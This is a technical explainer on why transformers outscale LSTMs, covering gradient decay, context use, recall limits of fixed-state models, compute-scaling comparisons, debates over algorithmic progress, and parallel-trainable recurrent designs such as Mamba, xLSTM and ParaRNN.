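With a factor of 0.9 per step, a signal becomes nearly 40,000 times weaker over 100 steps. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so training adds up the signals from all distances, and the nearby ones dominate the total. A signal's strength over long distances depends on whether the factor is persistently below or above 1, as *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) notes, because larger factors can offset a few small ones.

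*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows when this happens in a plain recurrent network. Each factor combines the recurrent parameters $U$ with the slope of the squashing function, which is at most 1 for tanh and 1/4 for σ. If the most $U$ can stretch any vector is a factor below 1 for tanh, or below 4 for σ, the signal must vanish. A simple remedy for exploding signals is clipping, in which the training program scales down the total adjustment whenever it exceeds a threshold.

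Vanishing signals are harder to fix. In one test, Pascanu and colleagues gave a network a long stream of symbols with an A or a B near the start and another in the middle. The network had to report the pair in order at the end. Ordinary training failed on streams longer than 20 symbols, with or without clipping. When they added a penalty that kept the signal from shrinking or growing on its way back, the network succeeded every time on streams of up to 200 symbols. This shows that the network could represent the solution, but ordinary training had failed to find it.

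The LSTM eases the problem through its cell state. The factor along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ is the forget gate. The 1997 version had no forget gate, so this factor was exactly 1. With a forget gate at 0.99, more than a third of the signal survives 100 steps. But the gates also depend on the hidden state, and signals through that path can still vanish or explode, so LSTMs need clipping too.

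A difficulty remains even when the signal neither vanishes nor explodes. Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, call it the curse of memory. In the simplest possible memory, $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, an input's effect lasts roughly 10 steps with λ = 0.9 and roughly 100 with λ = 0.99. For inputs that are unrelated to one another, their formulas imply that raising λ from 0.9 to 0.99 typically makes the state about 3 times larger, but about 31 times more sensitive to a small change in λ. Because λ acts at every step, a longer memory accumulates the effects of more steps, so training has to adjust λ very carefully.

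LSTM gates also reduce this effect. For a forget gate to rise from 0.9 to 0.99, the input to its sigmoid must rise from 2.2 to 4.6, so an equal change in input moves the gate less as it approaches 1. Attention has no such chain of steps because it connects any two positions directly.

### How far back LSTMs looked

To save memory, practitioners training LSTMs on long texts usually used truncated backpropagation through time, which stops the backward pass after a fixed number of steps, say 100. The network's state still carries over from before the cutoff, but the gradient calculation counts the influence of anything earlier as zero. An LSTM may still retain information for 300 tokens if what it learned over shorter distances happens to extend that far, but prediction errors can't directly train it to do so.

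Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text a standard LSTM language model of the time used in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. They trained it on about a million words of news and, separately, on two million words of Wikipedia. At test time, removing everything more than 150 tokens back on news, or 250 on Wikipedia, raised perplexity by only about 1%.

The LSTM also treated near and distant text differently. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back didn't affect its predictions, but replacing them with random words did, so it apparently kept a rough idea of the distant text's topic but lost the word order. Predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200 tokens of context, while predictions of words like "the" needed only about ten.

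Truncation was probably not the main reason the benefit of extra context ran out. When Khandelwal and colleagues changed the truncation length, model size or dropout rate, overall perplexity changed, but the benefit ran out at about the same distance. Giving the LSTM a cache, a growing record of earlier words and their states, did help, especially with copying words from far back.

The datasets were tiny by later standards, so the short memory may be partly due to too little training data. A fair test needed much more text and a transformer trained on the same text.

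### LSTMs and transformers on the same data

Kaplan and colleagues ran that test in 2020. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same 23 billion tokens of web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens, and compared them by parameter count, excluding vocabulary embeddings. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens early in the context but fell behind on later ones.

The LSTMs did worse than the transformers on later tokens, where there was more text to remember, which suggests that their weakness was memory. If they had been bad at grammar or vocabulary, or if the training recipe had suited them badly, they should have done worse on early tokens too. The transformers' loss kept falling with position, roughly as a power law, and it fell faster in larger models.

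LSTMs match transformers on early tokens, but this comparison may slightly favor the LSTMs. Even modest transformers trained with a context of only 8 tokens could beat the largest transformers with a 1,024-token context on the very first tokens, because they could devote all their capacity to those tokens. An LSTM that makes little use of distant text might have a similar advantage.

The paper describes the experiment only briefly and plots the LSTM curves without fitting an exponent to them, so it gives no slope to compare with the transformer's. It compares the models by parameter count, which doesn't show how much extra compute or time an LSTM would need. The choice of measure can matter, since transformers that reused the same parameters in several layers did slightly better than standard ones for their parameter count but slightly worse for their compute.

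Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that more training data lowers the loss mainly by letting a model use tokens further back. A model can use a statistical link between tokens *n* positions apart only once it has enough data to distinguish that link from chance. The researchers measured how fast such links weaken with distance and how much prediction improves as the context gets longer. From these two measurements alone, they predicted data exponents of 0.19 for a collection of children's stories and 0.14 for Wikipedia. Both agreed well with the results from transformers they trained.

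If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, a network that cannot use text beyond some distance should stop benefiting from this mechanism once the data reveal longer links. It is hard to apply this to LSTMs with much confidence yet, because the distances in the experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, which an LSTM handles well. They also leave open the possibility that recurrent designs share the transformer's exponent and differ only in the coefficient.

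### Copying and exact recall

The weakness of a fixed state is clearest when a network has to repeat its input exactly. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that holds for any such network, however many parameters it has. A state of *b* bits can take at most $2^b$ values, and each value leads to one output, because everything the network writes after reading the text depends on that state. There are $26^{300}$ strings of 300 letters, so telling them apart takes about 1,410 bits. With fewer bits, some strings must end in the same state, and the network can correctly copy at most one string per state.

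In practice, though, networks fail before they reach this limit. Forty-five 32-bit numbers can hold 1,410 bits, and a state of 1,000 such numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Jelassi and colleagues tested what networks learn by training them to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They used transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network from 2023 that can train in parallel, each with about 160 million parameters. Their LSTM had 40 million, the most they managed to train. The best fixed-state model needed 100 times as many examples as the transformers to learn the task. The LSTM could learn to copy shorter strings but never learned the task at that length.

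In another test, all the networks learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters and then had to copy longer ones. The LSTM's and Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. The transformers' accuracy declined more gradually, and one transformer with a specially designed position code was nearly perfect at 1,000 letters.

Two blocks are enough for a transformer to use an easy method of copying the string. It looks in the original string for the last few letters it wrote, then writes the letter that follows them. The trained transformer seems to use something similar, because its accuracy dropped when the string contained the same run of five or more letters twice, which makes the lookup ambiguous.

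The difficulty also appears in models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues gave models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Both kinds of model were trained on the same text, and Mamba models usually predicted it slightly better than transformers of the same size. A model can therefore have a good average loss and still be poor at recalling details from earlier text.

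Fixed-state models do much better when they receive the question before the text. In a similar lookup task by Jelassi and colleagues, this order let the models ignore everything that did not match. They worked perfectly on texts longer than those in training and beat some of the transformers. A fixed state has trouble mainly when any detail might matter later.

In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case, where the questions come last. A network reads pairs such as A 4, B 3, C 6, F 1, E 2, and then has to give the numbers for A, C, F, E and B (4, 6, 1, 2 and 3). They proved that to solve this task in general, any recurrent model needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. In their experiments, enlarging the state almost always improved recall within each type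 of network, but some types recalled much better than others with a state of the same size.

They also trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens:

| Measure | Transformer | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, all tokens (lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.48 |
| Perplexity, tokens that call for recall | 1.74 | 1.96 |
| Perplexity, other tokens | 8.10 | 8.29 |
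| Accuracy on FDA, an information-extraction test | 73.2% | 12.9% |
| Average accuracy on common-sense questions | 47.6% | 46.8% |

Mamba's loss is higher by 0.12 on tokens that require recall and by 0.02 on the others. Because recall tokens are rare, the overall difference is only 0.03. The two models therefore look nearly equal on average loss, as they do on the common-sense questions, despite the large gap between them on FDA.

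### How much state long text needs

Random letters are the hardest text to copy because a network cannot compress them, whereas ordinary text is easier. When Jelassi and colleagues shuffled the words of natural passages, copying got harder for both kinds of model, but much more so for Mamba, whose largest version could no longer copy any passage of 300 tokens. For language modeling, the relevant question is how much a network has to remember about real text to predict what follows.

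In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) cut texts of length *L* in half and estimated how much information the halves share, meaning how much knowing the first half reduces uncertainty about the second. They used large language models to estimate the probabilities, and found that in old books and in Wikipedia the shared information grew as a power of the length, $L^{\beta}$, over thousands of tokens. When a network predicts the second half, it can use only the information about the first half that is stored in its memory. To capture all the shared information, the memory must therefore grow at least as fast as $L^{\beta}$.

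How much the memory must grow depends heavily on β. An early estimate, from very short texts, was 0.5, and a later estimate of 0.95 is probably too high. If texts become 100 times longer, the memory must grow by a factor of at least 10 if β is 0.5 and about 80 if it is 0.95. A transformer's record grows 100-fold, which is more than enough either way. A recurrent network can keep up only if its builders enlarge its state, which normally means a bigger model.

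Chen and colleagues then trained models on 4,096-token book passages and found much the same pattern as in the LSTM experiment. A 125-million-parameter transformer and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model did about equally well near the start of a passage, but the transformer did better later on. A 790-million-parameter Mamba model started ahead of a 355-million-parameter transformer but lost its lead by the later positions.

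So the LSTM's trouble with later tokens probably didn't come only from its old design or slow training. But the theorem is about growth, and does not give the length at which a particular state becomes too small. A large recurrent model might be good enough for the texts people use, and Chen and colleagues point out that it can also take fewer computing resources to run than a smaller transformer.

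### The cost of keeping everything

A transformer's record requires more computation as the text grows, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text doubles both the number of tokens and the average number of keys compared with each token's query, so the computation for attention quadruples. Better software can avoid storing the full table of scores, but the number of operations still grows with the square of the length.

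The compute a transformer needs to consult its context grows with the square of the context length, but it was a small part of the total while transformers were overtaking LSTMs. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this compute to that of the multiplications by parameters is the context length divided by 12 times the model's width. That comes to 5.6% for the first GPT and 1.4% for GPT-3, which had four times the context but 16 times the width. The ratio is much higher for long texts. For a model of width 4,096, it is 2% at 1,024 tokens and 67% at 32,768, and at a million tokens consulting the context takes about 20 times as much compute as the multiplications by parameters.

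A growing record also slows text generation, because the processor has to reread the whole record for each new token. In the tests of Arora and colleagues, the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer read a prompt of 4,096 tokens almost as fast as Mamba did, at 104 tokens per millisecond against 112. But when the models wrote new text, Mamba produced 25.7 tokens per millisecond and the transformer 1.0. Such differences are one reason researchers build hybrid models, which use attention in some layers for exact recall and a fixed state in the others. The differences in speed also matter for robot policies, which have to act in real time.

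## How large the gap is, and whether architecture changes the slope or only the offset

LSTMs fall behind transformers on later tokens in the context, but that doesn't show how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer, or whether that multiple grows with scale.

### The gain as a function of compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function instead of a single number. Suppose an old method reaches some loss with C operations, and a new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C) operations. Then f(C) is the gain at that budget. If both methods follow power laws above the same floor, with coefficient A and exponent *a* for the old method and A′ and *a*′ for the new one, setting the two losses equal gives

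$$f(C)=\left(\frac{A}{A'}\right)^{1/a'}C^{\,1-a/a'}$$

Unless the exponents are equal, a claim that the new method is "ten times more efficient" is therefore incomplete without a budget.

### A measurement with small models

Gundlach and colleagues trained three families of models on C4, a large collection of web text. The modern transformer includes improvements that became standard after 2017. The 2017-style transformer undoes four of them, in the activation function, the normalization, the position codes and the schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of parameter adjustments. The LSTM has one layer and mostly follows a strong recipe from 2017.

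The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, about twice the usual optimum, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. For each family, the researchers tried eight learning rates at 11 widths in short runs, then fitted a curve to set the learning rate for every size. They also removed dropout from the LSTM recipe because a test model reached a loss of 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it.

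They then took the lowest loss that each family reached at each level of compute, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results from 10¹⁶ operations upward:

| Model family | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |
| 2017-style transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |

The LSTM has the lowest coefficient, but the exponent matters more at realistic compute budgets. The coefficient is the loss above the floor that the curve would give at a single operation, and any real training run uses far more than that.

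To find the gain, let C be the LSTM's compute and C′ the compute with which the modern transformer reaches the same loss:

$$39.7\,C^{-0.067}=86.2\,C'^{-0.093}$$

Solving for C′ gives about 4,200 × C^0.72. The gain C/C′ is therefore about 0.00024 × C^0.28.

| LSTM compute | Loss above the floor | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 3.36 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.88 | 7.4 × 10¹⁵ | 14 |
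| 10¹⁹ | 2.12 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 49 |
| 10²² | 1.33 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

The gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. Using unrounded fits, Gundlach and colleagues get a gain of 7.9 at a loss of 3.4 above the floor and 29 at a loss of 2.5. If the transformer had improved only the coefficient, the two gains would be equal.

The factor is larger when the comparison starts from the transformer's compute. By the same fits, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match a modern transformer trained with 10²², which is 3,200 times as many. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly as compute increases, so it needs much more compute to reach the transformer's lower loss.

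The paper's estimates for 2023 appear to use this second direction, since the fits roughly reproduce them only that way. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the paper attributes a 352-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to 2017-style transformers with the balance of model size and data that Kaplan and colleagues recommended. Chinchilla's better balance contributes another factor of 3.7, and later changes, mostly mixture-of-experts models, contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold.

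The fitted lines for the two transformer families are almost parallel. By these fits, the modern version's gain over the 2017 style is about 1.1 at 10¹⁶ operations and 1.9 at 10²². Years of refining the transformer therefore changed the slope far less than switching from the LSTM did.

### How far to trust the numbers

These LSTMs were very small, even smaller than their parameter counts suggest. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a width of 384, the table of token vectors takes up 19.3 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. Most of the LSTM's computation therefore went into scoring the vocabulary. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters are in the blocks.

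A wider LSTM would have a larger share of its parameters in the recurrent part, because that part grows with the square of the width, while the vocabulary table grows only in proportion to the width. The fitted line might then bend. Adding layers would also have increased the recurrent share, but two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones at every size the researchers tried, and had a flatter slope.

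The training texts were only 128 tokens long, which should have helped the LSTM, since it has little trouble predicting tokens near the start of a text. But its backward pass stopped after 32 tokens, which should have hurt it. The transformer's better slope on these short texts suggests that the LSTM's weaker memory of distant text isn't the whole explanation, unless the truncation caused much of the gap.

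Extrapolation is a bigger problem. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷ operations by the rule C = 6ND, so the LSTM's line is fitted to roughly one order of magnitude of compute, and the estimate for 2023 extends it by about five more. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of ±0.001 for the LSTM's exponent, but that interval accounts for scatter around the line, not the risk that the line bends or that a better recipe would move it.

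Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, a factor of 74. When they kept the coefficient fixed instead, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second range is less informative, because changing the exponent alone also changes the losses at budgets where the researchers had measured them.

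The tuning was reasonable but limited, since most LSTM settings other than the learning rate came from the 2017 recipe. Gundlach and colleagues warn that better, "golden" settings could narrow the gap or even change the slope, and note that researchers needed years to find the best way to scale transformers. Another group using the same tokenizer and similar data found transformer exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, which supports their transformer estimate. Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs to check their LSTM results against.

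A gain of roughly 7 to 14 at the tested budgets seems fairly reliable for this LSTM recipe. The figures in the hundreds and thousands are projections that depend on a slope nobody has checked with large LSTMs.

### Other estimates of the gap

*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) provides an independent test of the slope in speech. Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers on up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The models received the audio as 100 vectors per second and learned to predict the next vectors. The LSTMs had several layers, with residual connections and layer normalization, so they were closer to the transformer in those respects than Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM.

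Both families approached the same loss floor, but the scaling exponent was 0.167 for the LSTMs and 0.197 for the transformers. To halve the loss above that floor, an LSTM needed 63.5 times as much compute and a transformer 33.7 times as much. The LSTMs did better at small sizes, but the transformers overtook them as the models grew.

The slopes differ less here than in the text experiment. A thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.9 in speech and 6.9 in text. The speech models also minimized a different loss, the absolute error of predicted sound features rather than the cross-entropy of tokens. The transformer still has the better slope in both experiments, so one badly tuned LSTM recipe is less likely to explain the result. However, Droppo and Elibol report a single learning-rate schedule for all their models, and it may have suited one family better.

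Other comparisons measure the gap without showing whether it grows with scale. When Radford and colleagues replaced the transformer in the first GPT with an LSTM, the average score on language tasks fell by 5.6 points. Leaving out the pretraining on raw text lowered it by 14.8 points. Because the LSTM was tested at only one scale, the result cannot show whether the architecture changes the exponent or only the coefficient.

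In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used published results instead of new training runs. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla law, in which models become more efficient each year, to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In a further version, they multiplied the reducible loss of transformers by a constant. The fitted constant lowered that loss by 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2-fold compute gain (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7). The equivalent compute gain is large because loss falls very slowly as compute increases in the fitted curves.

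This estimate assumes a budget of 10²⁵ operations, but the figure for 10²² is almost the same, at 6.6. The two are close because the formula lowers the loss by the same percentage at every size, which allows the gain to grow only a little, so the similarity isn't evidence that the gain is constant. Ho and colleagues also tried formulas with exponents that changed over time. These fitted about as well as their preferred one, and the data were too noisy to show which formula was right.

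Gundlach and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues for a roughly 60-fold compute saving from the transformer, but Ho and colleagues were quoting an older translation comparison. In it, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system with 61 times less compute. Three years of other improvements also separated the two systems, so the transformer probably accounts for only part of the saving.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use the translation results of Vaswani and colleagues to estimate a 20- to 50-fold compute gain. But the two compute figures they compare the transformers with are for an ensemble of convolutional networks, not an LSTM. The single LSTM systems in the same results give a lower bound on the gain over LSTMs. On English to German, the small transformer beat both of them with six to seven times less compute. It is unknown how much compute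 an LSTM would have needed to match the transformer's score.

### Studies in which only the offset moved

Some older evidence suggests that architecture doesn't affect the exponent. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how error fell with more training data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For language modeling, they compared two- and four-layer LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which apply several transformations to the state at every step. They trained each design on subsets ranging from 0.1% to 40% of the billion-word dataset that Jozefowicz and colleagues had used.

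The loss of all these networks fell with data at the same exponent, 0.0656, to within about 1%. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% less accurate than the two-layer ones, but they improved at the same rate. In speech, two quite different systems also shared an exponent, 0.299. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper, and had not yet found anything that changes the exponent.

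They tested no transformers, however. All the word-level language models were recurrent networks with a fixed-size state, and so had the same basic limitation. (Their exponent of 0.0656 looks like the LSTM exponent of 0.067 above, but the resemblance is a coincidence. It describes the effect of data, not compute, and the fit has no floor.)

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, came closer to the comparison of interest. They trained models of about 300 million parameters to translate English into German, with up to 512 million pairs of sentences. One model was a standard transformer. Another was a hybrid, which read the English sentence with a transformer and wrote the German one with an LSTM. They fitted the curves with

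$$L(D)=\alpha\,(D^{-1}+K)^{p}$$

where D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, K reflects the model's limited capacity, and α and *p* are the coefficient and exponent. (The paper writes C for K.) A common exponent of 0.285 fitted both models well. The coefficients were 1.969 for the transformer and 2.011 for the hybrid. While data is the main limit, the hybrid could therefore make up for its worse coefficient with (2.011/1.969)^(1/0.285), or about 1.08 times as much data, whatever the target loss.

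This is a small penalty, but the hybrid still used a transformer to read the whole source sentence, so the LSTM never had to do that. Bansal and colleagues also chose a common exponent and found that it fitted, which is weaker evidence than separate estimates that turn out equal. They say they do not expect the rule to hold in every case and do not know whether it covers very different architectures.

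The fit gives both architectures the same exponent but different limits on the loss. With unlimited data, the loss approaches αK^*p*, which is 0.87 for the transformer and 0.97 for the hybrid. At the same number of parameters, the hybrid's loss would end up about 12% higher, and more data would not close that gap.

### Reconciling the two sides

Much of the disagreement disappears once scaling with data is separated from scaling with compute. In the two-variable law, the compute exponent αβ/(α + β) depends on both the data exponent β and the size exponent α. Suppose two architectures share the corrected Chinchilla value of β = 0.366, but one has α = 0.348 and the other α = 0.25. They improve equally fast with data, but their compute exponents are 0.18 and 0.15. The results of Hestness and Bansal on data could therefore be consistent with those of Gundlach and Droppo on compute.

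In the results of Hestness and colleagues, for example, two-layer and four-layer LSTMs improved with data at the same rate, with an exponent of 0.0656. But the best model size grew as the data to the power 0.69 for two layers and 0.78 for four, so the four-layer LSTMs needed more additional parameters for the same improvement. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, the compute exponent is 0.039 for two layers and 0.037 for four.

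Text length may matter too. The billion-word dataset consists of shuffled sentences, and Bansal and colleagues used sentence pairs. A model has little use for distant text in either case, so neither study could show the LSTM's weakness on later tokens. Text length can't explain everything, because Gundlach and colleagues also used short texts, of 128 tokens.

In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) compared variants of the transformer after finding the best balance of size, data and settings for each one. Earlier work on such variants had not done this, which they suggest is another reason it missed differences in slope. One variant repeats its middle blocks more times late in training, so the network becomes deeper as it learns. Another adds only a normalization step and a connection that feeds the output of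 an early block to later ones. Both changes improved the scaling exponent.

The deepening variant that gave each repetition its own parameters needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10²⁰ operations. The researchers then trained a version with 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the largest compute budget in their fit, and its loss matched the prediction. It needed 1.8 times less compute at that scale, and they project a factor of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations. This increase is good evidence against the rule that architecture never changes the exponent.

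The dispute depends heavily on what counts as a different slope. That projected gain grows by a factor of 1.5 over about four orders of magnitude. In Gundlach and colleagues' fits, the modern transformer's advantage over the 2017 style grows at almost the same rate, yet they treat it as independent of scale. Both increases are much smaller than the one for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, where the gain grows about thirteenfold over four orders of magnitude.

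Transformers probably have a better compute exponent than classical LSTMs. Two experiments in different domains found this difference, and the studies that found equal slopes compared more similar networks and measured scaling with data, not compute. The size of the difference is much less certain, and none of these experiments separates the effect of attention from the effects of the other changes that came with the transformer.

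### The 2026 dispute over sources of progress

If the gain from one invention grows with compute, it is hard to measure how fast algorithms have improved. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, algorithms would have become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2014 and 2023. They were cautious about this number because they had observed no gain that large in their data and because some inventions help only at scale.

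*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that the eight-month figure is mostly an artifact of the method. In its example, a field switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at the scale of 2025, the method would record a further tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed since the switch. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point about mixture-of-experts transformers, which appear to gain 63% in efficiency per year as budgets grow when measured against LSTMs, while their estimated advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

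According to the post, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, add up to perhaps a factor of ten. This is a rough guess by someone who disclaims expertise, but the experiments also suggest that the gains are modest. Gundlach and colleagues found that the four changes between their two transformers together gave only a 1.33-fold gain, although their separate gains multiply to 3.55.

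In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), Tillman uses figures from an earlier version of the Gundlach paper to estimate the total efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025. He gets 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, and 155-fold if it stays at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and about every 13 in the second. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Tillman adds that the gain from mixture-of-experts models probably also grows with scale, since two other studies estimate it at 7-fold and 20-fold at large budgets, while Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant factor of two.

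Tillman concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI progress more effectively than earlier estimates implied, because better algorithms would erode the limit more slowly. It would be hard to suppress an algorithm like the transformer while compute kept growing, because at a large enough scale even a poor implementation would obviously beat an LSTM. But he doesn't think past rates of progress settle what would happen if compute stopped growing, since larger budgets may make possible inventions quite unlike the earlier ones.

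Others give most of the credit to data. Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* lists better data and a handful of scale-dependent inventions as possible explanations for most of the measured gains.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the effects of better data and better model recipes. They trained combinations of seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and seven public text collections from the same period, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten relatively easy question-answering tests, because training loss isn't a fair comparison between models trained on different texts. At the largest amount of compute, better data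 gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes a gain of 3.7.

The modest gain from later recipes does not contradict a large gain from the transformer, because all seven recipes are transformers and the comparison begins after the switch from LSTMs. It fits the small difference that Gundlach and colleagues found between their two transformers, although the tests and the lists of changes differ. Patel and Han also warn against dismissing model research. In their view, its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible by preventing unstable training and memory shortages, which a comparison at equal compute does not capture.

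Data can also change the slope. Bansal and colleagues trained one translation model on German sentences paired with machine-made English translations, and the exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. None of their architecture changes moved the exponent nearly as much. A researcher who changes the data and the network together could therefore easily credit the wrong one with a better exponent.

The advantage of carefully selected data may shrink in larger models, though. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones can learn from almost everything. Tillman cites a study in which filtering helped at small compute budgets, but training on unfiltered data worked best with enough compute. Data mattered more than the model recipe at 10¹⁹ operations, but that may not hold at the budgets of the largest models.

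## Recurrent networks rebuilt for parallel training

Besides training step by step and having a small state, the LSTMs in these comparisons often had only one or two layers and none of the transformer's feed-forward layers. Researchers have since built recurrent networks without some of these handicaps. If such a network matches the transformer, the handicaps it removed came from the LSTM's design, not from recurrence itself.

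### Steps that a computer can merge

The usual way to make a recurrent network train in parallel is to make its update linear in the state:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$$

Here $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the current input but not on the previous state. Substituting the first step into the second gives $h_2 = (a_2a_1)h_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$, which has the same form as a single step, so a computer can merge the two before it knows the state they start from. LSTM steps cannot be merged this way because of the σ and tanh between them.

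The parallel scan uses this property to compute all the states together. In the example below, each pair holds the *a* and *b* of one step, and the state starts at 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original updates | (0.5, 4) | (0.5, 1) | (1, 2) | (0.5, 3) |
| After round 1 | (0.5, 4) | (0.25, 3) | (0.5, 3) | (0.5, 4) |
| After round 2 | (0.5, 4) | (0.25, 3) | (0.25, 5) | (0.125, 5.5) |

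In round 1, every step merges with the one before it. For step 4, the new *a* is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the new *b* is 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4. In round 2, every result merges with the result two places back, so step 4's *b* becomes 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5. The second numbers in the last row are the four states: 4, 3, 5 and 5.5. Working through the steps in order gives the same values.

For 1,024 tokens, the scan needs ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. It does more arithmetic in total, but a GPU can do all the merges in a round at once.

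When the state has *d* numbers, $a_t$ becomes a *d* × *d* matrix, and combining two such matrices takes about *d*³ multiplications. For *d* = 512 that is 134 million, compared with 262,144 to apply one matrix to one state. Designers therefore restrict the matrix. In Mamba, for example, each entry of the state has its own multiplier and does not affect the others.

Because the recurrence is linear, the gates of such a network can depend on the current input but not on the layer's hidden state. Stacking many layers partly makes up for this, since the input to a higher layer already contains information about earlier text.

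### A table instead of a vector

Linear updates also make a larger state affordable. The mLSTM is the main cell of xLSTM, a redesign of the LSTM by a group that includes Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors. Its state is a table $C_t$, which stores values under keys much as attention does:

$$C_t = f_t\,C_{t-1} + i_t\,v_t k_t^{T}$$

The forget gate $f_t$ and input gate $i_t$ are now single numbers for each head, computed from the current input. Multiplying the table by a query, $C_t q_t$, reads a value back. (The full cell also rescales the result and applies an output gate.)

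Suppose both gates are 1, and the cell stores the value (3, 5) under the key (1, 0) and the value (2, 7) under the key (0, 1). The table is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}3 & 2\\ 5 & 7\end{pmatrix}$$

and the query (1, 0) returns (3, 5). If a later token stores (4, 1) under the key (1, 0), the same query returns the sum of the old and new values, (7, 6). A lower forget gate would weaken the outdated value, but it would weaken (2, 7) as well.

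Gated DeltaNet can replace one value and leave the rest alone. Its update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\left(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{T}\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{T}$$

where $I$ leaves a table unchanged, α sets how much of the whole table survives, and β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one under the same key. With α and β both at 1, the query (1, 0) now returns (4, 1), and (2, 7) is intact. With β at 0.5 it returns (3.5, 3), halfway between the old value and the new. The update is still linear in $S$, so its steps can still be merged.

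The table is still a fixed-size memory. Keys with two entries can point in only two perpendicular directions, so a third key must overlap with the others and blur the values stored under them. Real keys have around a hundred entries, so overlap becomes unavoidable only after around a hundred keys.

### ParaRNN

It is also possible to keep the nonlinear update and still train in parallel. ParaRNN, a method that Danieli and colleagues developed at Apple, treats the states at all positions as the unknowns of one system of equations and solves it with Newton's method. The computer starts with a guess for every state. At each position it computes the error $r_t$, the difference between what the update would produce from the previous guess and the current guess. It also computes the slope $J_t$ of the update at that point. The corrections to the guesses then follow a linear recurrence,

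$$\delta_t = J_t\,\delta_{t-1} + r_t$$

which a parallel scan can solve. The computer adds the corrections to the guesses and repeats the procedure.

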